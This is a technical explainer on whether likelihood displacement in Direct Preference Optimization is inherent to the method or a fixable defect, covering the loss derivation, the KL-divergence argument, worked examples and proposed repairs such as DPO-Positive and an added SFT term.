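# Whether likelihood displacement is inherent to Direct Preference Optimization or a fixable failure

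## How DPO works and how a preferred response can lose probability

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between pairs of answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique used to train ChatGPT. DPO spread quickly, and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used it or a variant. Lambert adds that leading models still rely extensively on such methods because they are simple.

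DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Surprisingly, training often lowers the probability of the better answer, while lowering that of the worse answer even more. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and they disagree about whether it is inherent to DPO or a defect that a better loss or better data would remove.

### Preference pairs, rewards and the reference model

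A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x*, written π(*y*|*x*), is the product of its tokens' probabilities. These products are very small, so researchers use their natural logarithms. A response with log probability −10 has a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and each further drop of 1 divides the probability by about 2.7.

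Each DPO training example consists of a prompt *x*, a preferred response *y*⁺ and a dispreferred response *y*⁻. Many papers call the responses "chosen" and "rejected", or "winner" and "loser". In the original recipe, the model to be trained generates both responses and human raters pick the better one, which makes the data on-policy. Off-policy data come from another source. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, according to Lambert, the developers took preferred responses from Qwen 3 32B and dispreferred ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B.

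Before DPO, developers normally train the model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of the example responses. A frozen copy of the resulting model serves as the reference model, π_ref, and DPO trains a second, initially identical copy. When no SFT model exists, Rafailov and colleagues recommend making one by SFT on the preferred responses in the preference data, as they did for their dialogue experiments. SFT may therefore have already raised the probability of a preferred response before DPO begins, and part of the later dispute depends on this.

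Comparisons have to become numbers somehow. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward *r*(*x*, *y*), and that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

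Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a difference of 1.1 gives about 75%. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these predictions.

Classical RLHF fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then uses reinforcement learning to find the policy π (the language model, seen as a rule for producing responses) that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

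The KL divergence here is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, so the second term penalizes moving away from the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the policy could drift towards text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

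### Deriving the loss

DPO exploits the fact that this objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where the normalising constant *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. With a little algebra the objective becomes −β KL(π‖π\*) + β log *Z*(*x*). The last term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the best policy, the RLHF optimum.

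Computing π\* from this formula is impractical, because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues instead ran the formula backwards and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β log *Z*(*x*) is the same in both rewards, so it cancels in the subtraction. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that a language model can compute. Putting the model under training, π_θ, in place of the unknown π\*, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed preferences, gives the DPO loss:

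$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each of the two terms inside the sigmoid is an implicit reward, β times the log of the ratio between the trained model's and the reference model's probability for a response. Grouping the same terms by model instead of by response gives another useful form. Let the margin be the log probability of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. The loss for a pair is then

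$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\text{margin under } \pi_\theta - \text{margin under } \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]\big)$$

and since the reference model never changes, the trained model affects this loss only through its margin.

The cancellation means DPO doesn't have to compute *Z*(*x*), but it also removes a threshold from the loss. At the RLHF optimum, a response is more probable than it was under the reference model exactly when its reward exceeds β log *Z*(*x*). Without that threshold, a single comparison provides information about how far apart two responses should be, but not about whether their probabilities should rise or fall together.

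β still controls how far the model moves from its starting point. Suppose raters prefer one response to another three times out of four, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.1. To match that preference, the model's log-probability margin between the two responses must exceed the reference model's by 1.1 if β = 1, and by 11 if β = 0.1. A smaller β therefore goes with larger changes in log probability. Rafailov and colleagues tried values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 in their experiments on generating positive film reviews. Lambert notes that the best choice depends on the model and the data.

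The gradient of the loss shows why most people expected the preferred response to gain. For one pair it is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^-) - \hat r(x,y^+)\big)\,\big(g^+ - g^-\big)$$

where *r̂* is the implicit reward, and *g*⁺ and *g*⁻ are the gradients of the log probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses. A training step moves against the gradient of the loss, so it combines an upward push on the preferred response with a downward push on the dispreferred one, and both pushes are stronger when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly. The 2023 paper describes the update in those terms. Both pushes act on the same parameters, however, and the downward one can take the preferred response with it.

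### A worked example

In an example with a single preference pair and β = 0.1, the model and its reference are identical before training, with log probabilities of −10 for the preferred response and −11 for the dispreferred one. Training then lowers the model's log probabilities to −12 and −16.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the preferred response | −10 | −12 |
| Log probability of the dispreferred response | −11 | −16 |
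| Margin | 1 | 4 |
| Implicit reward of the preferred response | 0 | −0.2 |
| Implicit reward of the dispreferred response | 0 | −0.5 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.554 |

At the start the two margins are equal, so the loss is −log σ(0) = log 2 ≈ 0.693. After training, the margin has grown by 3, and the loss, which DPO minimises, has fallen to −log σ(0.1 × 3) = −log 0.574 ≈ 0.554. Even so, the preferred response has lost 2 units of log probability and keeps only *e*⁻², about 14%, of its original probability, while the dispreferred response keeps 0.7%.

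If the preferred response had instead risen to −9 and the dispreferred one had fallen to −13, the margin would still be 4 and the loss would still be 0.554. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes that DPO optimises the relative margin and does not directly constrain absolute likelihoods or how probability moves among all the other outputs. Someone who watches only the loss and the margin during training would therefore miss the preferred response's fall. The original DPO code, which Lambert reproduces, logs the two implicit rewards separately, so the fall appears there as a negative reward for the preferred response.

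Real training runs can follow the same pattern. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports the log probabilities of GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, during DPO on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. Between the first pass and the thousandth, the average log probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3 for preferred responses and from −258.9 to −436.9 for dispreferred ones, widening the average margin from 11.7 to 128.6. These numbers are large because log probabilities add up over all the tokens in a response. More than half of the fall for preferred responses came within the first hundred passes. A thousand passes over 100 pairs is far from normal practice, so the run is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its usual size.

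### Likelihood displacement, benign and catastrophic

The name and the definition come from Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Let θ_init and θ_fin be the model's parameters before and after training on a preference dataset *D*, and suppose that training has lowered the loss. Likelihood displacement has occurred over the dataset if

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in D} \ln \pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{fin}}}(y^+\mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in D} \ln \pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{init}}}(y^+\mid x)$$

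and it has occurred for a single pair if ln π_θfin(*y*⁺|*x*) < ln π_θinit(*y*⁺|*x*).

The condition on the loss excludes runs in which training failed. The definition counts a drop of any size in the preferred response's probability and ignores the dispreferred response, though in practice its probability usually falls too. The dataset version compares averages, so a few steep drops can produce displacement even when most preferred responses gain probability. DPO normally starts from the reference model, so a pair shows displacement exactly when the implicit reward of its preferred response ends below zero. Plots of falling "chosen rewards" therefore show the same change as plots of falling log probabilities.

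Displacement can occur even when the model ranks the two responses correctly. In the worked example, the preferred response ends up about 55 times as probable as the dispreferred one, up from 2.7 times at the start. Razin and colleagues also found displacement in their experiments while the preferred response remained more probable than the dispreferred one.

The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so any probability the pair loses goes to other responses. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are substantially worse. Their simplest experiment produced both kinds. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the answer was a single token. They ran one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, then applied DPO to one prompt at a time, and averaged the results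 over ten runs. With "Yes" preferred to "No", the probability of "Yes" in Llama-3-8B fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its largest drop, but the tokens that gained notably were other forms of "Yes", in lower case or with a space in front. With "No" preferred to "Never", the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

The size of the drop in the preferred response's probability is a poor guide to whether displacement is benign or catastrophic. When "Sure" was the preferred token and "Yes" the dispreferred one, the probability of "Sure" in Llama-3-8B fell only from 0.98 to 0.39, a smaller drop than in the benign case above, yet "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that gained probability. The two kinds of displacement are easy to tell apart when responses are single tokens. For responses of ordinary length, Razin and colleagues concede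 that it is difficult to describe which responses gain probability, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as how the model behaves after training.

### The dispute since 2024

Pal and colleagues reported in February 2024, in *Smaug*, that the preferred response can lose probability during DPO. They proposed DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty when that response drops below its reference probability. In April, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) argued from the KL divergence, in *From r to Q*, that the fall "may be expected". Two of that paper's four authors, Rafailov and Finn, had helped to invent DPO. In October, Razin and colleagues introduced the term likelihood displacement, along with an account of its causes and a way to reduce it by filtering the data.

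Researchers in the two lines of work have seldom responded to each other directly. In the April paper, Rafailov and colleagues cite Pal and colleagues for the observation but do not discuss their fix. Razin and colleagues respond to one point in the April paper by showing that displacement also occurs in models trained without SFT, but they do not address the KL argument.

Later papers mostly treat the two positions as one. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) credits Pal, Rafailov and Razin with identifying a failure of DPO to promote preferred responses, although Rafailov and colleagues had called the fall in likelihood expected. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites all three in one group of eleven references. It uses "probability displacement" to mean a tendency for the probabilities of both responses to go to zero, which is much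 stronger than Razin's definition. *MaPPO* (2025) is unusual in giving both explanations, Pal's from the gradient and Rafailov's from the KL divergence, but it concludes that DPO "inevitably" lowers the likelihood of the preferred response, where Rafailov and colleagues said only that this "may be expected".

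## The case that the fall is expected

*From r to Q* argues, under the heading "Likelihoods should decrease when using DPO", that falling probabilities are normal. Rafailov and colleagues present their argument as the first mathematical explanation of an effect that researchers and companies had noticed. They attribute the belief that DPO raises the likelihood of preferred responses to a "surface level interpretation" of the method. Their argument starts from an identity that holds for any two language models, then applies it to a reference model fine-tuned on preferred responses.

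### The KL identity

Take many responses written by the reference model and average their implicit rewards under some other policy π:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

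Inverting the fraction changes the sign of its logarithm, and the average of this new logarithm is, by definition, the KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative, so the average implicit reward is never positive.

Why can't it be positive? For every positive number *t*, log *t* is at most *t* − 1, with equality only at *t* = 1. Putting π/π_ref in place of *t* gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right] \;\le\; \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}-1\right) = \sum_y \pi - \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} = 1 - 1 = 0$$

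A model's probabilities over all responses sum to one, so training can't make everything the reference model tends to write more likely. Some responses can gain probability, but the losses on others weigh at least as much in the average.

At the start of DPO, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so the average implicit reward is zero. Rafailov and colleagues argue that unless the reference model is already the RLHF optimum, the KL divergence between the two models must be positive at the end of training, so the implicit rewards "must decrease in expectation to converge". Their identity relating the average reward to this divergence is for single tokens, but it has the same form for whole responses.

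The RLHF objective penalizes KL(π‖π_ref), an average over responses from the trained model, while the identity contains KL(π_ref‖π), an average over responses from the reference model. Over the trained model's own responses, the average implicit reward is +β KL(π‖π_ref), which is never negative. So on average, training raises the probability of the responses the trained model generates and lowers the probability of those the reference model generates.

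### From the reference model's responses to the preferred ones

Rafailov and colleagues concede that the identity only requires implicit rewards to fall on average over the reference model's responses, so those of the preferred responses could still rise. But they describe it as common practice to make the reference model by SFT on the preferred responses alone. If that SFT works perfectly, the reference model's responses have the same distribution as the preferred ones, so the identity also applies to the average over preferred responses. Under this assumption, they conclude that the implicit rewards of preferred responses "must go down".

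SFT raises the average log probability of the preferred responses. If it has raised that average as far as it can, any change to the model's output distribution will lower it. DPO changes that distribution, so we should expect the average to fall.

The likelihood falls slowly near the reference model, because for small changes the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. Moving half as far produces about a quarter of the fall. By this argument, the fall should be slight in a short, cautious training run and large in a run that takes the model far from its reference.

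*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports measurements consistent with this explanation. After SFT, most of both the preferred and dispreferred responses had high likelihoods, which left plenty of room to fall. On test data, the likelihoods of both dropped sharply after DPO.

### The summarization experiment

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO training with and without prior SFT. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of forum posts with human comparisons of their summaries, and used the default settings of the original DPO code.

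With SFT first, the implicit rewards of both the preferred and the dispreferred summaries declined while the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the average implicit reward showed "little discernible trend", and the implicit rewards of the preferred summaries stayed above zero. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), a related method for general sequential decision-making, showed a similar contrast on a bin-picking dataset, where the implicit rewards fell after SFT and rose without it.

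The second result is consistent with the identity, which concerns text sampled from the reference model. A model without SFT rarely writes anything like a TL;DR summary, so the plotted summaries, which came from the dataset, started with low probability and could rise. The model's own typical output must have lost probability during DPO.

This is decent evidence that the starting point matters, but weaker evidence for the exact mechanism. Rafailov and colleagues show curves for one language model on one dataset, and they do not specify which summaries they used for SFT. In the original DPO paper's summarization experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used a reference model trained on human-written summaries, while the preference pairs came from "a different, but similarly-trained, SFT model". If the later run used the same kind of reference model, its SFT data did not include the preferred responses.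 Prior SFT also can't be the only cause, since Razin and colleagues found displacement without it.

Rafailov and colleagues expect the fall but still see a risk in it. They warn that after SFT on preferred responses, DPO makes everything in the dataset less likely and shifts the probability to "extrapolated responses", with a risk of over-fitting. Extrapolated responses are outside the dataset, so no rater has compared them with anything. The model's preference for them depends entirely on how its training on other responses generalized.

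### An average can fall while the best response rises

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and training changes their probabilities as follows.

| Response | Reference model | Trained model | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.336 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.405 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.693 |

The average log ratio over the reference model's samples is 0.5 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.405 − 0.2 × 0.693 = −0.092, as the identity requires. Yet A's probability has risen by 40%. If this trained model is the RLHF optimum, A also has the highest reward, because at that optimum responses with higher rewards always have higher ratios.

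If the SFT assumption holds in full, A, B and C make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the preferred responses. The average log probability of the preferred responses then falls by 0.092, which counts as likelihood displacement over the dataset, even though half of them become more likely. If raters had preferred A every time, the average would have risen by 0.336. The identity alone therefore doesn't make every preferred response less likely, and it lowers their average log probability only if they resemble the reference model's samples.

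### How closely preferred responses match the reference model

The match doesn't have to be perfect, and a slightly longer identity shows how much a mismatch matters. Let *p*⁺ be the distribution of preferred responses to a prompt. For any π,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^+}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(p^+\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p^+\,\|\,\pi)$$

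The first term on the right measures the mismatch between the reference model and the distribution of preferred responses, and it is the most that the average log probability of those responses can rise. The second term measures the same mismatch for the model after DPO. The average log probability therefore falls exactly when DPO increases the mismatch.

*From r to Q* sets the first term to zero. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), published two months later, uses an "approximately equal" sign for the same step, which is more accurate. The quality of the approximation depends on where the preference data come from.

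It is very good when the reference model wrote both responses in each pair. Keeping the winner of two samples can at most double how often a response appears, so *p*⁺ is never more than twice π_ref. The first term is then at most log 2, or about 0.69, for an entire response, even without SFT on preferred responses. Stricter selection raises this limit to log 6, or about 1.8, in one set-up in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), which takes the best of six responses according to a reward model. Both limits are small next to the fall of about 61 in the GPT-2 run described earlier.

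Such a limit does not settle whether a fall happens, which also depends on β. If the trained model in the table is the RLHF optimum with β = 1, and raters following the Bradley-Terry model compare pairs sampled from the reference model, identical pairs included, then A, B and C make up about 60%, 26% and 14% of the preferred responses. Their average log ratio is −0.001, which is almost no change. With β = 0.1, the same trained model corresponds to reward differences a tenth as large, so raters choose almost at random. The shares are then about 51%, 30% and 19%, and the average log ratio is −0.082. Equivalently, if the preferences are held fixed, a smaller β moves the trained model further from the reference model, which makes a fall more likely.

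With off-policy data, the reference model may assign very low probability to the preferred responses when a much stronger model wrote them, as Qwen 3 32B did for Olmo 3. The first term can then be large, and the identity gives no reason to expect a fall unless SFT on those responses comes first.

SFT on the preferred responses doesn't always come before DPO. Rafailov and colleagues call the practice common and say that the original DPO paper recommends it, although that paper recommends it only when no SFT model is available. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* treats it as a setting to tune, and tests each of its data sources with and without it. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe a typical recipe that uses UltraChat, a dataset of conversations, for SFT and a separate dataset, UltraFeedback, for DPO. The second step of the argument doesn't cover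 that recipe as it stands.

When developers do fine-tune on preferred responses, this SFT has the target that the argument needs. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) identifies that target as the distribution of preferred samples. Reaching it is harder, since a dataset often has just one preferred response per prompt and SFT normally stops long before the model has memorized that response.

The limits above apply to fresh preferred responses drawn from the same source as the training data. The training responses themselves have much more room to rise in probability. A single response with log probability −247 could in principle rise to 0 if the model memorized it. For the GPT-2 run, *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* tracks the same pairs that the model trained on, and a thousand passes gave the model ample opportunity to memorize the preferred responses. Their probabilities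 fell anyway, and the KL identity doesn't explain why.

The argument is therefore stronger for held-out data, such as the test responses in *DPO-Shift* or the evaluation set in Rafailov and colleagues' June 2024 paper. For training pairs, it also depends on SFT having already brought the likelihood of those responses close to its maximum.

### Whether training reaches the optimum

Rafailov and colleagues state their conclusion for a policy at convergence, with π\* in the final formula, but the direction of the fall doesn't depend on convergence. The identity holds for every policy, so wherever training stops, if the model differs from its reference, the reference model's typical responses have lost probability on average.

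KL(π_ref‖π\*) is a fixed number at the RLHF optimum, so an expected fall should level off at a predictable depth as training converges. Experiments show little sign of this. In the GPT-2 run, the decline slowed a lot after the first hundred passes, but preferred responses still lost another 28 units of log probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* tracks individual responses over four passes through the data, and 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three.

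Part of the reason is that a typical dataset contains each comparison only once, with one winner. The DPO loss for that pair keeps shrinking as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. If the data instead showed raters favouring one response three times out of four, the best margin would be finite. The gradient shrinks for pairs the model already separates well, so training slows but does not converge. In experiments with the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, Rafailov and colleagues likewise found that the model kept drifting from its reference during a single pass through the data.

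A model that overshoots the optimum has a larger KL divergence from its reference model than is optimal under the RLHF objective. The identity still predicts that the likelihood of preferred responses will fall, but it can't justify a fall that large. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still hold that DPO lowers this likelihood much more than it should.

### An explanation without DPO in it

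The identity contains two distributions and does not refer to preference pairs, margins or the sigmoid. It would therefore hold if π came from reinforcement learning, from SFT on a different dataset or from random changes to the parameters. The CPL experiment illustrates this, since a different algorithm on a different kind of task showed the same dependence on SFT.

This generality is a strength, because the argument doesn't rely on details of neural networks or on any particular dataset. If it is right, the fall is inherent in moving away from a model that already fits the preferred responses, whether by DPO or by another method. But because the argument is so general, it doesn't show whether DPO lowers the probability of those responses more than another method would. Testing that would require a comparison with reinforcement learning on the same data.

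Lambert, by contrast, attributes the fall to the fact that DPO's optimization only increases the margin between the two responses. If so, a different loss should behave differently from the same starting point, and sometimes it does. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions* reports that replacing the DPO loss with its own alternative, SquaredPO, reduced the share of initially falling responses that kept falling from 99.63% to 4.21%. The identity is compatible with this, since a loss that holds the model closer to its reference also produces a smaller KL divergence. But the identity doesn't predict the difference, so the choice of loss must explain part of it.

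An experiment by Wang and colleagues gives the hill picture some indirect support. They argue that SFT and DPO learn the same kind of implicit reward, and they alternated the two, splitting the data for each into four parts. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of how often a judge prefers a model's answers, the win rate rose from 5.3% to 7.0% after the first round of DPO and fell to 5.1% after the next round of SFT. It rose again after the second and third rounds of DPO and fell after the SFT that followed each. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two objectives conflict in their setting. If DPO takes a model down from a peak of SFT likelihood, further SFT should pull it back up and undo DPO's gains. However, they measured win rates rather than the probabilities of preferred responses, and the fourth round of DPO brought no gain.

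### From "expected" to "inevitable"

Later papers have stated the claim more strongly than the argument allows. *MaPPO* uses the word "inevitably" in a sentence that attributes the conclusion to Rafailov and colleagues. Lan's 2026 doctoral dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, includes the MaPPO work and repeats the sentence, so the two are not independent readings of the original.

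Saying that the likelihood "inevitably" falls leaves out the conditions on that claim, partly because the original wording varies. Rafailov and colleagues write that the fall "may be expected" when they introduce the identity, that the likelihood "must go down" once they have assumed SFT on preferred responses, and that it "should decrease" in their summary. The strong version holds only on average, and only if the reference model matches the distribution of preferred responses and the model changes during training. Their June 2024 paper also calls decreasing likelihoods "even necessary for improvement", a claim about the quality of the model that the KL identity can't support by itself.

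In Lan's own example, an arithmetic question with two correct answers, DPO lowered the log probability of the preferred answer from −14.3 to −121.5. MaPPO, which weakens the downward push on the dispreferred answer, raised it to −10.4. One pair can't refute a claim about averages, but the KL identity alone doesn't easily explain a fall of 107 on a correct answer when a modified loss produced a small rise.

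## The case that the fall is a defect to repair

Cases like Lan's arithmetic example, in which DPO made a correct answer far less likely, motivate the opposite view. Developers collect preferred responses because they want the model to produce them. If training makes those responses less likely, something has gone wrong, even if the loss falls. Most repairs proposed in 2024 therefore added a term to the DPO loss that depends on the preferred response's own probability, not only on the margin.

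### Where lost probability is lost competence

In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue that the probability of the preferred response should rise, or at least not fall, when that response is worth copying. One such case is distillation, where a strong model writes the preferred responses for a weaker one to imitate. Another is mathematics and coding, where the preferred response can be a human demonstration.

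A fall in the preferred response's probability does more harm when few other responses are acceptable. A request for a poem has many good answers, so the lost probability can go to other good ones, but a mathematics problem usually has only one correct result. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives an example of a policy with a DPO loss of zero that assigns probability 0.2 to the preferred response, none to the dispreferred one and 0.8 to a third. If the third response is a program that doesn't run, the model fails four times out of five.

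The RLHF optimum supports the view that the fall is a defect. Suppose a model solves a problem one time in eight, correct solutions have reward 1, wrong ones have reward 0, and β = 0.1. The formula for π\* then makes every correct solution almost eight times as probable as it was under the reference model. The KL identity still holds, because the wrong solutions lose probability. So if DPO makes correct solutions less likely in such a case, it has failed to reach the optimum it was derived to reach. The argument is weaker for better reference models, because if a model already solves the problem nine times out of ten, the probability of correct solutions can rise only slightly.

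Early experiments were consistent with this view. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) reports that DPO hurt a Mixtral-8×7B model on most reasoning tasks and lowered the likelihood of preferred responses, while the paper's own method, NCA, raised that likelihood and performed better. *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (2024) compared DPO, NCA and a third method, KTO, on a 7-billion-parameter model. Methods that ended training with a higher implicit reward for preferred responses performed better, with KTO first and DPO last. The comparison covers only three methods, which also differ in other ways, so it suggests a link but does not isolate the cause.

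The argument depends on the preferred response being good, but a preference label only shows that it beat one alternative. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that about 80% of the winning responses in UltraFeedback came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Making such responses more likely could make that model worse. Yuan and colleagues also accept that the ideal behaviour is unclear when both responses come from a model still in training, as in the original RLHF procedure.

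### DPO-Positive

Pal and colleagues' repair, DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty inside the sigmoid. Cho and colleagues give its loss in a form equivalent to

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\Big(\hat r(x,y^+)-\hat r(x,y^-)-\lambda\max\big(0,\,-\hat r(x,y^+)\big)\Big)\right]$$

When the preferred response is at least as probable as it was under the reference model, its implicit reward is zero or more and the penalty is zero, so the loss is the same as DPO's. Below that level, the penalty grows in proportion to the fall in log probability, with its strength set by a constant λ. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) reports that Pal and colleagues used values of λ from 5 to 500.

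In the earlier worked example, DPO gave the same loss, 0.554, whether the preferred response's log-probability fell from −10 to −12 or rose to −9. With λ = 5, DPO-Positive also gives a loss of 0.554 for the rise, but it gives 1.103 for the fall, which is higher than the 0.693 at the start of training.

The penalty does not guarantee that the preferred response keeps its probability, because the model can offset the penalty by lowering the dispreferred response further. If the preferred response stays at −12, the model can still bring the loss down to 0.554 by pushing the dispreferred response to −26 instead of −16. Cho and colleagues object that DPO-Positive, like DPO, can reach its optimum by driving the dispreferred response to zero probability while the preferred one has any probability above zero. With a larger λ, the dispreferred response has to fall further to offset the penalty, to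 about −1,016 at λ = 500.

Pal and colleagues traced the fall to pairs with a small edit distance, where changing a few tokens turns one response into the other. For example, two solutions to a sum might differ only in one digit halfway through. Using Pal's assumptions and a simplified model, Yuan and colleagues calculated how a single DPO step changes the probability of each token in the preferred response of such a pair. The tokens before the differing digit keep the same probability because the upward and downward pushes on them cancel exactly. The correct digit gains probability, and every token after it loses some.

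The later tokens lose probability because their contexts differ. Suppose the next word has probability 0.9 after the correct digit and 0.8 after the wrong one. The push on a token's score is proportional to one minus its probability, so DPO pushes the word up by 0.1 for the preferred response and down by 0.2 for the dispreferred one. If the two contexts share parameters, the net push is downward. Over a long shared ending, these decreases can outweigh the preferred response's gain at the digit.

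Yuan and colleagues tested whether similarity between the two responses causes the fall by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The preferred label's log probability rose when each response was a single word. It fell when both responses ended in the same extra words, and fell further when that ending was longer. Similarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because Razin and colleagues found displacement with single-token responses, which have no shared ending.

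Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on the TL;DR summaries with several losses. The log probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses tended to fall under DPO, but the preferred response's log probability rose consistently under DPO-Positive, which adds the penalty.

### The SFT term

A simpler repair trains on the preferred response directly. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) added an ordinary SFT loss to DPO, divided by the response's length in tokens:

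$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{|y^+|}$$

They started from Llama-2-70b-chat and sampled 20 or 30 solutions to each problem. They used solutions with the right final answer as preferred responses and those with a wrong one as dispreferred responses. They set α to 1 in all experiments. The table gives test accuracy, in percent, after one round of training on GSM8K (school word problems), ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (competition problems).

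| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on preferred responses | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on preferred responses, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the SFT term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

The gap on GSM8K is large, and running SFT before DPO did not close it. The log probability of preferred responses rose during training with the term but fell without it, especially after SFT, as the KL argument would predict. SFT alone raised the log probabilities of both preferred and dispreferred solutions, which may be why it did worse than DPO with the term. Three more rounds of sampling and training raised GSM8K accuracy to 81.6%.

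On the other two tasks, ARC-Challenge and MATH, the log probability of preferred responses under plain DPO barely rose but did not clearly fall. Adding the term still improved the MATH result by more than five points, so it must do something besides preventing displacement. Much of that gain may come from extra training on correct solutions, since SFT alone reached 16.8%. GSM8K is better evidence for the repair view because DPO with the term beat both plain DPO and SFT alone by a wide margin.

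Pang and colleagues mostly used preferred and dispreferred solutions generated by the model being trained, and they say it is unclear whether the term is necessary when responses come from other models. They also leave open how the method would perform on general instructions that have no clear best answer.

The worked example shows how the term changes the gradient. Suppose the preferred response is ten tokens long and training has lowered the log probabilities of both responses, to −12 and −16. The table gives the weight each loss puts on raising the preferred response and on lowering the dispreferred one.

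| Loss | Upward weight | Downward weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.043 | 0.043 | 1 |
| DPO with the SFT term, α = 1 | 0.143 | 0.043 | 3.3 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.401 | 0.067 | 6 |

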